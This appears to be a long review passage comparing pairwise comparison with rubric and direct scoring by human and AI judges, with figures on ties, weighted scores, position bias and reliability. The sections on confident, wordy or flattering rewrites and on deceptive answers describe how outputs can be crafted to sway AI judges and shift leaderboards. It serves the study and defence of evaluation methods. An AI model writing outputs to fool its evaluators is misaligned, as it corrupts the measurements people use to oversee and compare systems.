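A prompt that asks for depth and completeness tends to produce longer text, so a judge who prefers longer documents would often match the intended order. Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing the relationship between length and intended quality. They estimate that about 66% of pairwise comparison's advantage over chance was associated with length.

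The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges choose the better document 67% of the time when it is longer and 45% of the time when it is shorter. The midpoint is 56%, so length moves the result by 11 points in either direction. Of the 17 points above chance when the better document is longer, 11 would come from length and 6 from other differences.

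If the 66% applies to the lawyers' comparisons, they would have been correct about 56% of the time without help from length. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, but the methods may not be equally good, because longer documents can also meet more of a rubric's criteria. Some of the length effect is also legitimate, since completeness was one of the six qualities.

Other surface features also predicted the choices to some extent. The researchers trained simple models on word count, sentence length, reading difficulty and the number of headings and list items, then had them predict which document a judge would prefer. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.67 for the lawyers, 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini.

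### Whose idea of quality?

The most experienced lawyers matched the intended order least often. Lawyers with up to seven years of experience chose the intended winner in about 74% of their comparisons, while those with 20 years or more did so in only 55.7%. The most experienced group had just seven lawyers, so this could be chance. It might also mean that senior lawyers value things the prompts didn't vary, such as getting to the point.

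Yang and colleagues suggest that comparison did better because it takes less mental effort and because it lets lawyers use knowledge they find hard to put into a rubric. If the use of such knowledge were the main reason, comparison should help senior lawyers most, since they have the most of it. But in individual judgments, its advantage over rubrics was 5 percentage points for lawyers with at least 20 years of experience and 19 points for those with four to seven. The researchers say their design can't fully separate the two explanations.

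*LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026), a later benchmark, ranks responses by the pairwise preferences of several expert attorneys. It doesn't require a single correct order, because the attorneys may reasonably disagree. Guha suggests building separate leaderboards for individual attorneys, where a senior partner's unusual choices would count as preferences, not mistakes.

### Were the rubrics a fair opponent?

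*SoK*, the October 2026 review of legal grading, calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics when the aim is to rank answers. It also raises several objections to JudgmentBench. The first is that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real documents are usually better in some respects and worse in others, which makes choosing between them harder.

Yang and colleagues tested this with mixed profiles, in which a document might be excellent in nuance but intermediate in completeness. In each pair, the document intended to be better had the higher average level. GPT-5.4 judged 1,500 pairs and matched the intended order 58% of the time when comparing documents and 45% of the time when scoring with the rubric. The gap was about as large as for neighbouring levels in the original documents, so it doesn't seem to arise because the qualities moved together, at least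 for this one AI judge.

The review also objects that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. Harvey's experts wrote them, and a separate group of lawyers applied them. In a sample of five rubrics with 84 items, 80% of the items matched one of the six qualities, but most of those were about completeness. A document that took clearer positions or handled ambiguity better might therefore score only slightly higher. When asked at the talk whether the problem was just that the rubrics weren't good enough, Yang and colleagues replied that the rubrics were more rigorous than most because experts wrote them, but that a full answer would require comparing preferences with the best possible rubrics.

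The way the documents were produced may also have made the rubrics perform worse. According to *SoK*, real answers differ in which issues they address, and rubrics capture that well. A weak lawyer may miss a clause altogether, but a strong model told to write an "intermediate" answer may still mention the clause and analyse it less deeply. A criterion that checks for the clause will then give that answer the same points as a better one.

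No lawyer in the experiment gave a document a single overall mark without a rubric. Such marks might have matched the intended order nearly as well as the comparisons did.

Even if comparison orders documents better, a bare preference doesn't explain itself. The review points out that it gives a student no reasons and no feedback. German law entitles exam candidates to the essential reasons for their grade. (The review's author works on AI judges that use rubrics, and acknowledges that this may bias the reading of the evidence.)

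Yang and colleagues largely agree about what rubrics are for. They think rubrics summarize overall quality less well than researchers often assume, but are still valuable for showing why one output is better than another and for letting outsiders check what an evaluation measures. For legal evaluations, they suggest comparing outputs by default and using rubrics when an evaluator needs to know why one is better. A law firm choosing between two AI tools could have its lawyers compare the tools' drafts, then use a rubric to find out what the losing tool's drafts leave out.

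## How well AI judges agree with people and with each other

All eight AI judges in the lawyers' experiment did better by comparing documents than by scoring them with rubrics, but those documents came from prompts designed to make them differ in quality. Most studies of AI judges use ordinary outputs and compare the judge's results with human ratings. When a model judges the same outputs by both methods, the method that agrees better with those ratings depends on the model and on how the researchers turn its output into a score.

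### Early results on summaries

*LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) tested small open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on *SummEval*, which has 16 machine-written summaries for each of 100 articles. For direct scoring, the model gave each summary a number from 1 to 10. For comparison, the prompt showed two summaries and asked, for example, which was more coherent. The winner was the one whose label, "Summary A" or "Summary B", the model gave the higher probability. The researchers ran every pair in both orders, which took 240 comparisons per article, and ranked the summaries by win rate.

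A year later, Liu and colleagues tested PAIRS, their sorting method, on the same dataset. In its simplest form, PAIRS needs at most 49 comparisons to rank 16 summaries, but the version in the table needs more because it allows for uncertain judgments. The figures in the table are rank correlations with the human scores.

| Judge | Study | Coherence, scored | Coherence, compared | Consistency, scored | Consistency, compared | Relevance, scored | Relevance, compared |
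|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | Liusie and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Llama-2-13B | Liusie and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | Liu and colleagues | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Liu and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Liu and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

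Pairwise comparison did better than direct scoring in 13 of the 15 cases. Both exceptions concern factual consistency with the article, where 86.7% of the summaries had the top human score, so few pairs had a meaningful winner. Crowd workers had the same trouble when they had to rank summaries that didn't repeat themselves at all.

The large gains in the first two rows exaggerate the benefit of comparing. Each summary took part in 30 comparisons but got only one score per prompt, and the model drew that score at random according to its probabilities instead of giving the most likely one. A stronger model also did much better at direct scoring. ChatGPT's scores, which Liusie and colleagues quote from another study, reached 0.45 for coherence and 0.44 for relevance, close to what FlanT5-3B achieved by comparing.

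On a second dataset, of podcast summaries, Llama-2-13B's correlation with human ratings of individual summaries rose from 0.25 with scoring to 0.46 with comparison. The smaller Llama-2-7B's scores for individual summaries barely correlated with human ratings (0.03), but its average scores ranked the summarisation systems well (0.89), and comparison did no better (0.88). As with the crowd workers' coherence scores, averaging removed most of the noise in individual scores.

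The PAIRS study also tested Llama-2-7B, whose comparisons of coherence on *SummEval* reached only 0.17, compared with 0.28 in the earlier study. The two studies used different prompts and chose pairs differently, so differences of 0.1 between studies are weak evidence about the methods themselves.

The scores may be poor because the model favours certain numbers. Liu and colleagues tested this by adjusting an AI judge's scores so that each grade became as common as it was among the human scores. If the judge's only fault were giving too many 4s, this should have fixed it. But the average error for coherence on *SummEval* rose from 0.78 to 0.86 points. On a set of short stories, the error fell from 1.62 points but was still 1.16. They conclude that the models' standards differ from people's, and that the difference matters less when the model compares outputs instead of scoring them.

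All these judges are much weaker than current models. Newer studies use stronger judges and get more information from each score, which changes the results considerably.

### Reading a score from the model's probabilities

Before a language model prints a grade, it calculates a probability for every possible next word or number. An evaluator who records only the printed grade loses the rest. Suppose a judge scores two summaries from 1 to 5 and gives these probabilities, with nothing on 1 or 2:

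| | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Most likely grade | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4 | 4.2 |
| Summary B | 35% | 60% | 5% | 4 | 3.7 |

The printed grades tie at 4. The weighted score multiplies each grade by its probability and adds up the results. For summary A, that is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.2, so A comes out ahead. If the model gives some probability to answers that aren't grades at all, the evaluator divides by the total probability of the grades:

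score = (sum of grade × probability) / (total probability of all grades)

Wang and colleagues compared this weighted average with the single most likely answer in 120 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, some of which involved two outputs at once. The weighted average was more accurate in 92 of them.

For direct scoring, nearly all of the gain from using weighted scores instead of the most likely grades came from breaking ties. On RewardBench, a collection of paired chat answers with one marked as preferred in each pair, GPT-4o's weighted scores favoured the preferred answer in 72% of the pairs that its most likely grades had tied, compared with 50% from random guessing. Since 17% of pairs had tied, breaking those ties should add 0.17 × (72 − 50) = 3.7 percentage points to accuracy, and the actual gain was 4.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, which tied more often, the same calculation gives 6.7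 points, and the actual gain was 7.1.

A finer scale doesn't prevent ties if the evaluator still uses only the most likely grade. When Wang and colleagues replaced the nine-point scale with a 99-point one, GPT-4o's ties rose slightly, from 17% to 20%. Models keep giving the same few scores. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the campaign advertisements in one set either a 1 or an 8 out of 9. Training data may be one cause. In one large collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent".

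Weighting helps only if the model spreads its probability over several grades. Llama-3.3-70B usually put so much probability on one grade that its weighted scores clustered almost as much as the grades it printed. Asking for a written explanation before the grade has a similar effect, because the explanation already commits the model to a grade. Asking for one cut the spread of GPT-4o's grades on RewardBench by more than half.

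Some companies reveal few or none of their models' probabilities. An evaluator can then approximate the weighted score by asking for the score several times with random sampling switched on and averaging the answers. Each answer must be newly generated. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of judge reliability, Anand (2026) found that 99.8% of the repeated requests had at first returned a stored copy of the earlier answer, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

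The same idea works for comparisons. Suppose a judge gives summary A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 40% when A comes second. Counting the two verdicts gives a tie. Averaging the probabilities gives A 65%, so A wins. In one test by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B could also declare a tie, and combining the two orders this way raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

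### When weighted scores match comparison

The table shows how often four judges picked the right answer on RewardBench, with a tie counting as half right. The direct scores come from prompts that didn't ask for an explanation. The pairwise comparisons use probabilities from both orders of the two answers, with or without an explanation, whichever worked better for that model.

| Judge | Most likely grade | Weighted score | Comparison |
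|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 69.7% |

All four judges did better with comparison than with their most likely grades. The three small models did even better with weighted scores, but GPT-4o did best with comparison. Wang and colleagues think a model has to be quite capable to make use of a second answer in the prompt.

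The summary studies suggest the opposite, since their small models gained a lot from pairwise comparison. Weighted scores don't fully explain the difference. Liu and colleagues also tested G-Eval, a scoring method that combines weighted scores with more detailed instructions. On the Newsroom set of news summaries, Mistral-7B's correlation with people's coherence ratings was 0.32 with plain scoring, 0.36 with G-Eval and 0.55 with PAIRS. An evaluator using a small judge model therefore can't assume that either method will work better on a new task.

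Licht and colleagues tested larger models on three kinds of political text. The judges rated how much fear of immigration people expressed in survey answers, how negative campaign advertisements were, and how much members of Congress were grandstanding instead of seeking information. For the reference, the researchers took comparisons that people had made in earlier studies and turned them into latent qualities with the Bradley–Terry model. The AI judges either compared the same pairs in both orders or scored each text from 1 to 9, with weighted scores. In both cases, the prompt included five examples with answers. These are the rank correlations with the human reference:

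| Judge and method | Immigration fear | Negative advertisements | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B, comparison | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, weighted score | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, comparison | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weighted score | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Scoring did at least as well as comparison, even though the reference came from comparisons, which should have favoured comparison if anything. Scoring also needed only one prompt per text instead of dozens. Licht and colleagues found that, without weighting, comparison was better than scoring.

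Rank correlation ignores how far apart texts are, and scoring was sometimes worse than pairwise comparison at estimating those distances. For grandstanding, Qwen-2.5-72B's weighted scores had a typical error of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for its pairwise comparisons. Researchers who only need the order of the texts can accept the larger error, but it may be too large for those who need the distances.

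The judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. For the advertisements, experts' direct scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the reference from the human comparisons, while Qwen-2.5-72B's scores had a correlation of 0.91. For the immigration data, the researchers gave four new annotators a sample of the pairs that the model's scores and the human reference ordered very differently. The annotators agreed with the model in the vast majority of cases, although two of them were study authors. Some of an AI judge's apparent errors are therefore errors in the human data.

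Comparisons were still useful for training a judge. Licht and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a model far smaller than Qwen-2.5-72B, on pairs of texts that people had compared. The trained model scores each text on its own, without further comparisons. With only 500 training pairs, it ranked the grandstanding texts slightly better than the best large model (0.67 against 0.66). Training it directly on scores took more data to get similar results.

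### How much of comparison's lead comes from ties

Recent studies with stronger judges still find large advantages for comparison, but they mostly use the printed grade. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges notice when an assistant misuses what it knows about a user. In one of its 403 scenarios, a user insists on an online-only college course, then later gets regular working hours and says a hybrid course would be fine. The good answer recommends hybrid courses too, while the bad one still filters out everything that isn't fully online. The two answers are meant to be otherwise similar.

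Five judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, compared each pair in both orders and picked the good answer 89.0% of the time. When they scored the answers separately from 1 to 5, the good answer got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs.

But 35.9% of the pairs tied, and the bad answer scored higher in only about 1.1%. When the scores differed, the good answer scored higher 98% of the time. If a coin toss settled the ties, scoring would be right in 81% of pairs and would trail comparison by 8 points instead of 26. The judges could also tell many of the tied answers apart when they compared them directly. Comparison was right in 89.0% of all pairs, and only 64.1% were untied, so it must have been right in at least 69% of the tied ones.

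The side-by-side display also gives the judge a hint, because two similar answers that differ on hybrid courses draw attention to the point in question. An assistant's user sees only one answer, and *PERSEVALBENCH* warns that success in comparison doesn't show that a judge could spot the error in that answer alone. In a separate test, judges looked at single answers and said whether each used the history properly. On a sample of 100 scenarios, two people caught 76% of the errors on average and wrongly objected to 5.5% of the good answers. Kimi K2.5 caught 68% of the errors, the most among the four judges with published results, but objected to 26% of the good answers.

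Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied ties when AI judges are used to pick the best of several generated answers to a prompt, a common use. GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different numbers. It also compared 7,000 pairs of answers directly, with ties allowed. The study used a quality score that came with the data as the reference.

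| | Scoring | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct with ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |

Comparison gained 20 points in the last row. In pairs where the scores had tied but the reference had a preference, comparison was right 78.5% of the time, or 28.5 points better than a coin toss. Since about 60% of pairs had tied scores, settling those pairs accounts for roughly 0.6 × 28.5 = 17 of the 20 points. The rest comes from better decisions on the other pairs. (The sample included 500 pairs with one deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the task easier.)

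A judge with finer scores might have closed much of this gap without comparing answers. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's comparisons on RewardBench were 6.5 points more accurate than its most likely grades, and that using weighted scores instead of those grades closed 4.0 points of that gap. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human judgments, weighted scores closed 2.7 of 6.8 points. So for this judge, coarse scores explain roughly half of comparison's lead, and the rest may come from seeing both answers together.

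Comparing answers can also help less when there are more than two to choose from. Landesberg notes that it didn't always help in stricter tests with four answers and a limited number of calls to the judge.

Ties are easy to overlook because the usual measures of agreement can look good despite them. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get good answers from every system and others get bad ones, so a judge can agree with the reference by giving higher scores to the answers to easier prompts, even if it can't tell which answer to a given prompt is best. When GPT-5's scores were used to choose among four answers, they achieved only 21% of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice. The same could happen with summaries, since some articles are easier to summarise than others. An evaluator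 who wants to choose between summaries should therefore measure agreement among summaries of the same article.

### When the human standard comes from scores

In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) found that comparing replies to hate speech did worse than scoring them in some cases. They tested 12 open models, the largest with 141 billion parameters. Experts had scored the replies for qualities such as relevance and coherence. The models scored each reply and also compared replies to the same message, answering A, B or tie. The researchers then turned the models' scores into comparisons by letting the higher-scoring reply win.

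In selected set-ups, these converted scores agreed with the experts better than direct comparisons did. For coherence, Qwen-2.5-72B's chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.35 using converted scores and 0.25 using direct comparisons. For Mixtral-8x7B, the figures were 0.34 and 0.07.

The reference may have given direct scoring an advantage here. The experts never compared two replies, so the researchers converted the experts' scores into comparisons too. For coherence, half of the 450 pairs tied, largely because the experts had given 95% of all replies a 1 or a 2 out of 5. A model had to answer "tie" on those pairs to be correct, which favors converted scores because scores on a short scale often tie. A model that correctly saw a small difference between two replies the experts had scored 2 would be marked wrong for reporting it.

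GPT-5 called a tie in only 3.9% of Landesberg's pairs. A judge that rarely calls ties would score badly against this reference, however good its choices were. Two-way choices, with no tie option, would suit it better. Anyone testing an AI judge should collect human judgments in the same form the judge will use in practice, or at least report how the results change when tied pairs are excluded.

### Would another judge give the same ranking?

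The studies so far compare AI judges with people, while Anand asks whether different AI judges would rank the same systems in the same order. If one model scores several AI systems on a set of prompts, a system may get a high average because it is good, because the prompts happened to suit it, or because this judge scores its style higher than other judges would. As with human raters, using more prompts reduces the effect of lucky prompts but doesn't correct for how this judge scores style.

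This puts a ceiling on reliability when there is only one judge. If *S* is the variance of the real differences between systems, and *J* is the variance that comes from judges' individual tastes for particular systems, then

ceiling = *S* / (*S* + *J*)

If *S* is 4 and *J* is 1, the ceiling is 4/5 = 0.8. Ten thousand prompts would bring the reliability closer to 0.8 but never above it. Averaging the scores of two judges halves *J*, which raises the ceiling to 4/4.5 = 0.89.

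In the scoring part of the study, AI judges used one general rubric to score answers from 0 to 5. The answers came from up to 42 systems, not counting repeat samples. The prompts came from three public benchmarks and a set of prompts that Anand chose because systems' answers to them differed a lot in quality. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of a judge already on the panel. The right-hand column leaves out these three.

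| Prompts | Ceiling with all nine judges | Ceiling with six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |
| Selected set | 0.746 | 0.929 |

For comparison, the ceiling was 0.986. Four judges compared the answers of 12 systems with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 prompts, judging each pair of answers in both orders. The judges hardly disagreed about which systems won more often, so a single judge was enough to rank the systems reliably.

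Comparison's advantage over scoring is smaller than the gap between 0.986 and 0.600. With current judges, scoring reached 0.929 on the selected set and 0.918 on Arena-Hard. The 0.986 for comparison also came from a small sample, with only 11 systems and 19 prompts left after incomplete data was removed, and its 95% interval is 0.934 to 1.

Those systems ranged from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.4-mini, and judges agree more easily when systems differ widely in quality. Without the models from 2023, the ceiling for comparison was 0.954 or 0.974, depending on the order of presentation, and the lower end of the interval was 0.824. Anand argues that even 0.824 is above every ceiling for scoring, but counts only the ceilings from 0.600 to 0.798. Three of the four scoring ceilings with current judges are higher than 0.824. Comparison probably produces more agreement between judges, but the study doesn't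 establish how much more.

A better scoring prompt can also raise agreement. When Anand replaced the general rubric with MT-Bench's prompt, which uses a 1-to-10 scale and supplies reference answers for some questions, the ceiling for the same systems and test prompts rose from 0.623 to 0.798. To reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 test prompts, an evaluator would have needed 18 judges with the general rubric but only 3 with MT-Bench's prompt.

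### The advantage of being shown first

Pairwise comparison had its own problem in this study, a bias toward the answer shown first. With the same judges and prompts, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. If two systems were equally good, the one shown first would win about 54% of the time.

Anand also collected 53 improvements in win rate from published papers. The median was 7.0 points, less than the 8.6-point effect of position. An evaluator who always puts the new system first could therefore report an improvement of typical size where there is none. The effect also varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so subtracting 8.6 points from every result wouldn't correct it. Running every comparison in both orders removes the effect from the average.

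Even when each pair is judged in both orders, small differences in win rate are hard to detect. Anand estimates that with one judge and 30 prompts, two systems' win rates must differ by 19.1 points before the difference is clearly more than noise. With the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, they must still differ by 9.8 points. By this standard, 37 of the 53 published improvements were too small to detect with one judge and the benchmarks' usual number of prompts. That count is a rough estimate because it applies the noise from one small experiment to papers that used other prompts and judges. But it shows that judges can agree on the order of 11 very different systems and still be unable to tell which of the top two is better.

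### Agreement with judges and agreement with people

AI judges can agree with each other more than human experts do. Anand calculated how much judges' individual tastes mattered on *SummEval*, relative to the real differences between the 16 summarisation systems. The ratio was 0.07 to 0.13 for AI judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. These ratios put the ceiling at about 0.88 to 0.93 for a single AI judge, 0.75 for a single expert and 0.60 for a single crowd worker. All the judges scored the summaries directly, so AI judges can be fairly consistent about summaries without comparing them.

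The AI judges were better at giving consistent results than at matching the experts. When Anand went from one AI judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles, reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts' ordering of the systems rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Most of the later additions made no difference to that correlation. The judges found only 23–32% of the experts' top three systems, whatever the number of judges and articles. Picking three of the 16 systems at random would find 19% on average.

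The hate speech study found an even wider gap for comparisons. When OLMo-2-32B and Llama-3.3-70B compared replies for coherence, their chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.76, but neither model's agreement with the experts exceeded 0.21. Some of this gap may come from the tied expert scores. It may also arise because the two models respond to the same features and experts don't value them.

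Using models from several companies makes shared biases less likely. In a test with five open models, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family. But some biases are still common to many models. On the three public benchmarks, longer answers tended to get higher scores, and length accounted for 13–17% of the differences between systems.

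## When comparison makes an AI judge's errors worse

Seeing two outputs side by side makes small differences easier to notice, including ones unrelated to the criterion. An AI judge biased toward confident or wordy answers may therefore make more mistakes when it compares answers than when it scores them.

### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether distractor features in chatbot answers sway AI judges more under comparison than under scoring. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge preferred, then had a language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering. The model was told to keep all the facts and figures, even wrong ones. For example, one answer to a puzzle about a bus gave the wrong number of passengers, and the confident version called that number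 "indisputable". Judges switched to preferring the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases with comparison and 9% with scoring, and the three features had roughly equal effects.

The researchers also checked how often the judges recognized a tie. They used prompts with three format rules, such as using bullet points, and told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed the rules. When both answers followed all three, the right verdict was a tie. The judges usually gave such answers the same score but rarely called a tie when comparing them, even though the prompt allowed it.

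| Judge | Flips, compared | Flips, scored | Ties, compared | Ties, scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

Such flips can distort a leaderboard. When the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots sound more confident, those chatbots rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons but less in one based on scores.

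### Robust judges and insensitive ones

A low flip rate can mean that the judge ignores distractors or that it barely distinguishes between answers. For example, a judge that gives every answer a 5 never flips. Researchers can tell which explanation is true by adding a distractor to the worse of two answers, but not by testing only equally good answers.

| Type of judge | Two equally good answers, one more confident | A good plain answer and a worse, confident one |
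|---|---|---|
| Robust | Tie | Prefers the good answer |
| Insensitive | Tie | Tie |
| Distracted | Prefers the confident answer | Often prefers the confident answer |

Tripathi and colleagues also ran this harder test with the two larger judges. One answer followed all three format rules, while the other broke one, two or three of them and sounded more confident. When scoring, the judges rated the better answer higher about as often as they did without the confident tone. Their comparisons became much less accurate, most of all when the worse answer broke only one or two rules. A judge that gave nearly everything the same score would have failed this test, so insensitive scoring can't be the whole explanation for these two judges.

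However, the test covers only confident tone and rules that software can check, so it doesn't cover failures such as a summary leaving out an article's main point. The MT-Bench experiment, which produced the figures of 35% and 9%, had no planted quality differences, so scoring's low flip rate may still be partly due to insensitivity to such differences. A neutral rewrite would also have been a useful control, since some verdicts might change after any rewording.

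Two details of the study add to this doubt. The score-based ranking put GPT-4 among its three lowest chatbots, along with the far weaker LLaMA-13B, so that ranking's stability is weak evidence of its quality. In a published example about Arctic weather, the study also treats the confident version as following the format rules as well as the original does. But the rules forbid the words "yes" and "no", and the confident version calls the region "no place for the faint of heart". A judge that gave both versions the same score would have agreed with the study and missed a broken rule.

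An AI judge can also give two outputs the same score when their quality differs greatly. Landesberg found that when GPT-5 compared pairs it had scored equally, its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference gap was small and 94.1% when the gap was large.

In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in AI judges of recorded speech. They made some clips 6 decibels louder and changed nothing else. One judge, SQ-LLM, gave the louder and quieter clips identical scores but favoured the louder ones in comparisons. An evaluator who used only its scores would have avoided this bias without learning that it existed.

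Human listeners also preferred the louder clips, slightly more often than the judges did (61% against an average of 58%, with ties counted as half). The difference was larger when two clips had the same meaning but one used richer language, which the judges preferred 71% of the time, compared with 55% for people. Without the human figures, both preferences would have looked like faults found only in AI judges.

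### Answers that look good but miss the instruction

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) shows that comparison can make the same judge more accurate on ordinary answers and less accurate on deceptive ones. The study used 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench and 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial. In each LLMBar pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but does not. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human ones.

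| Judge | Ordinary answers, scored | Ordinary answers, compared | Deceptive answers, scored | Deceptive answers, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

With GPT-3.5-turbo, the weakest judge here, comparison did 16.3 percentage points worse than scoring on deceptive answers. With GPT-4o, it did only 1.9 points worse, a difference of 6 of the 319 pairs.

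For a weak judge, "more robust" can mean only that scoring does less badly than comparison. With scoring, GPT-3.5-turbo was right on little more than half of the deceptive pairs, about what guessing would achieve, so it mostly couldn't tell which answer followed the instruction. With comparison, it did much worse than guessing because it kept choosing the attractive answer.

Comparison's lead on ordinary answers comes partly from ties, because the MT-Bench scores were plain grades, which can be the same for both answers. Jeong and colleagues also tried probability-weighted scores on 358 ordinary pairs that human judges had not tied. Comparison still led, by 12.3 points with GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge and 3.6 with GPT-4o. For both kinds of answer, the choice of method mattered less with a stronger judge.

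To find out why comparison failed on deceptive pairs, the researchers had the judge list each answer's strengths and weaknesses before deciding. They then read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the answer it then chose.

Their main example is a request for a witty headline that sums up a study linking spinach to intelligence. Human raters preferred "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?" to "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!" The judge noted that "Win" might seem exaggerated and the tone too informal, but it chose the second headline because it was engaging and stated the benefit clearly. Many readers would agree with the judge, since the second headline reports the finding instead of turning it into a question. The task is so subjective that it is hard to tell whether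 a distractor misled the judge or the judge weighed the same qualities differently than the raters did.

In another of their cases, the instruction was to generate an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer described a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, and the other listed uses in cars, medicine and finance. When GPT-3.5-turbo saw both together, it preferred the list for its breadth, although the instruction was to give a single example.

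### Assessing each output alone before comparing

Jeong and colleagues propose a remedy called PREPAIR, which has two steps:

1. The judge sees each output alone, with the instruction, and writes an assessment of it.
2. The judge then sees both outputs and both assessments, and picks the better output.

In the vacuum cleaner example, the judge assessed the list separately and noted that it gave several examples when the user had wanted one. It then chose the vacuum cleaner answer in the final comparison.

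On the deceptive pairs, PREPAIR raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. When GPT-3.5-turbo wrote separate assessments with both answers in view, it reached only 37.6%, so for this model the benefit came mainly from assessing each answer without seeing the other.

GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 85.9% to 86.2%, a difference of one pair, and it did equally well with both answers in view. On ordinary answers, PREPAIR lowered accuracy by about 3 points for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 and made little difference for the other two. PREPAIR is therefore most useful when the judge is weak or when someone may have written the outputs to impress the judge.

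The extra computation is small for a full ranking because the judge can reuse its assessment of an output in every comparison that includes it.

### Choosing between nearly equal answers

Even without a planted distractor, comparison can produce a winner when two answers differ very little. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. The judges also scored every answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The average scores for the two answers to a question differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini.

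On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict. The judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on roughly three in ten questions, but on another 28%, more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from the most common one. The highest share for any question was 56%, which could exceed half because a judge could also call a tie.

Yagubyan concludes that forced choices exaggerate differences that barely exist. But these choices weren't strictly forced, since a tie was available, and a small gap in scores can still be real. Single scores varied with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of

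0.6 × √(2/50) = 0.12 points

GPT-4.1-mini's average gap of 0.36 is three times as large. When a judge picks the same answer 50 times out of 50, it is responding to something in the text, but repeating the comparison won't show whether that is a small advantage in quality or a distractor.

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that unstable verdicts on close pairs do little harm when the aim is to rank many texts. If two texts differ by 0.1 in Bradley–Terry quality, the better one should win only 52% of the time, so a wrong verdict hardly affects the ranking. If they differ by 3, the better one should win 95% of the time, so an unstable verdict indicates a problem with the judge.

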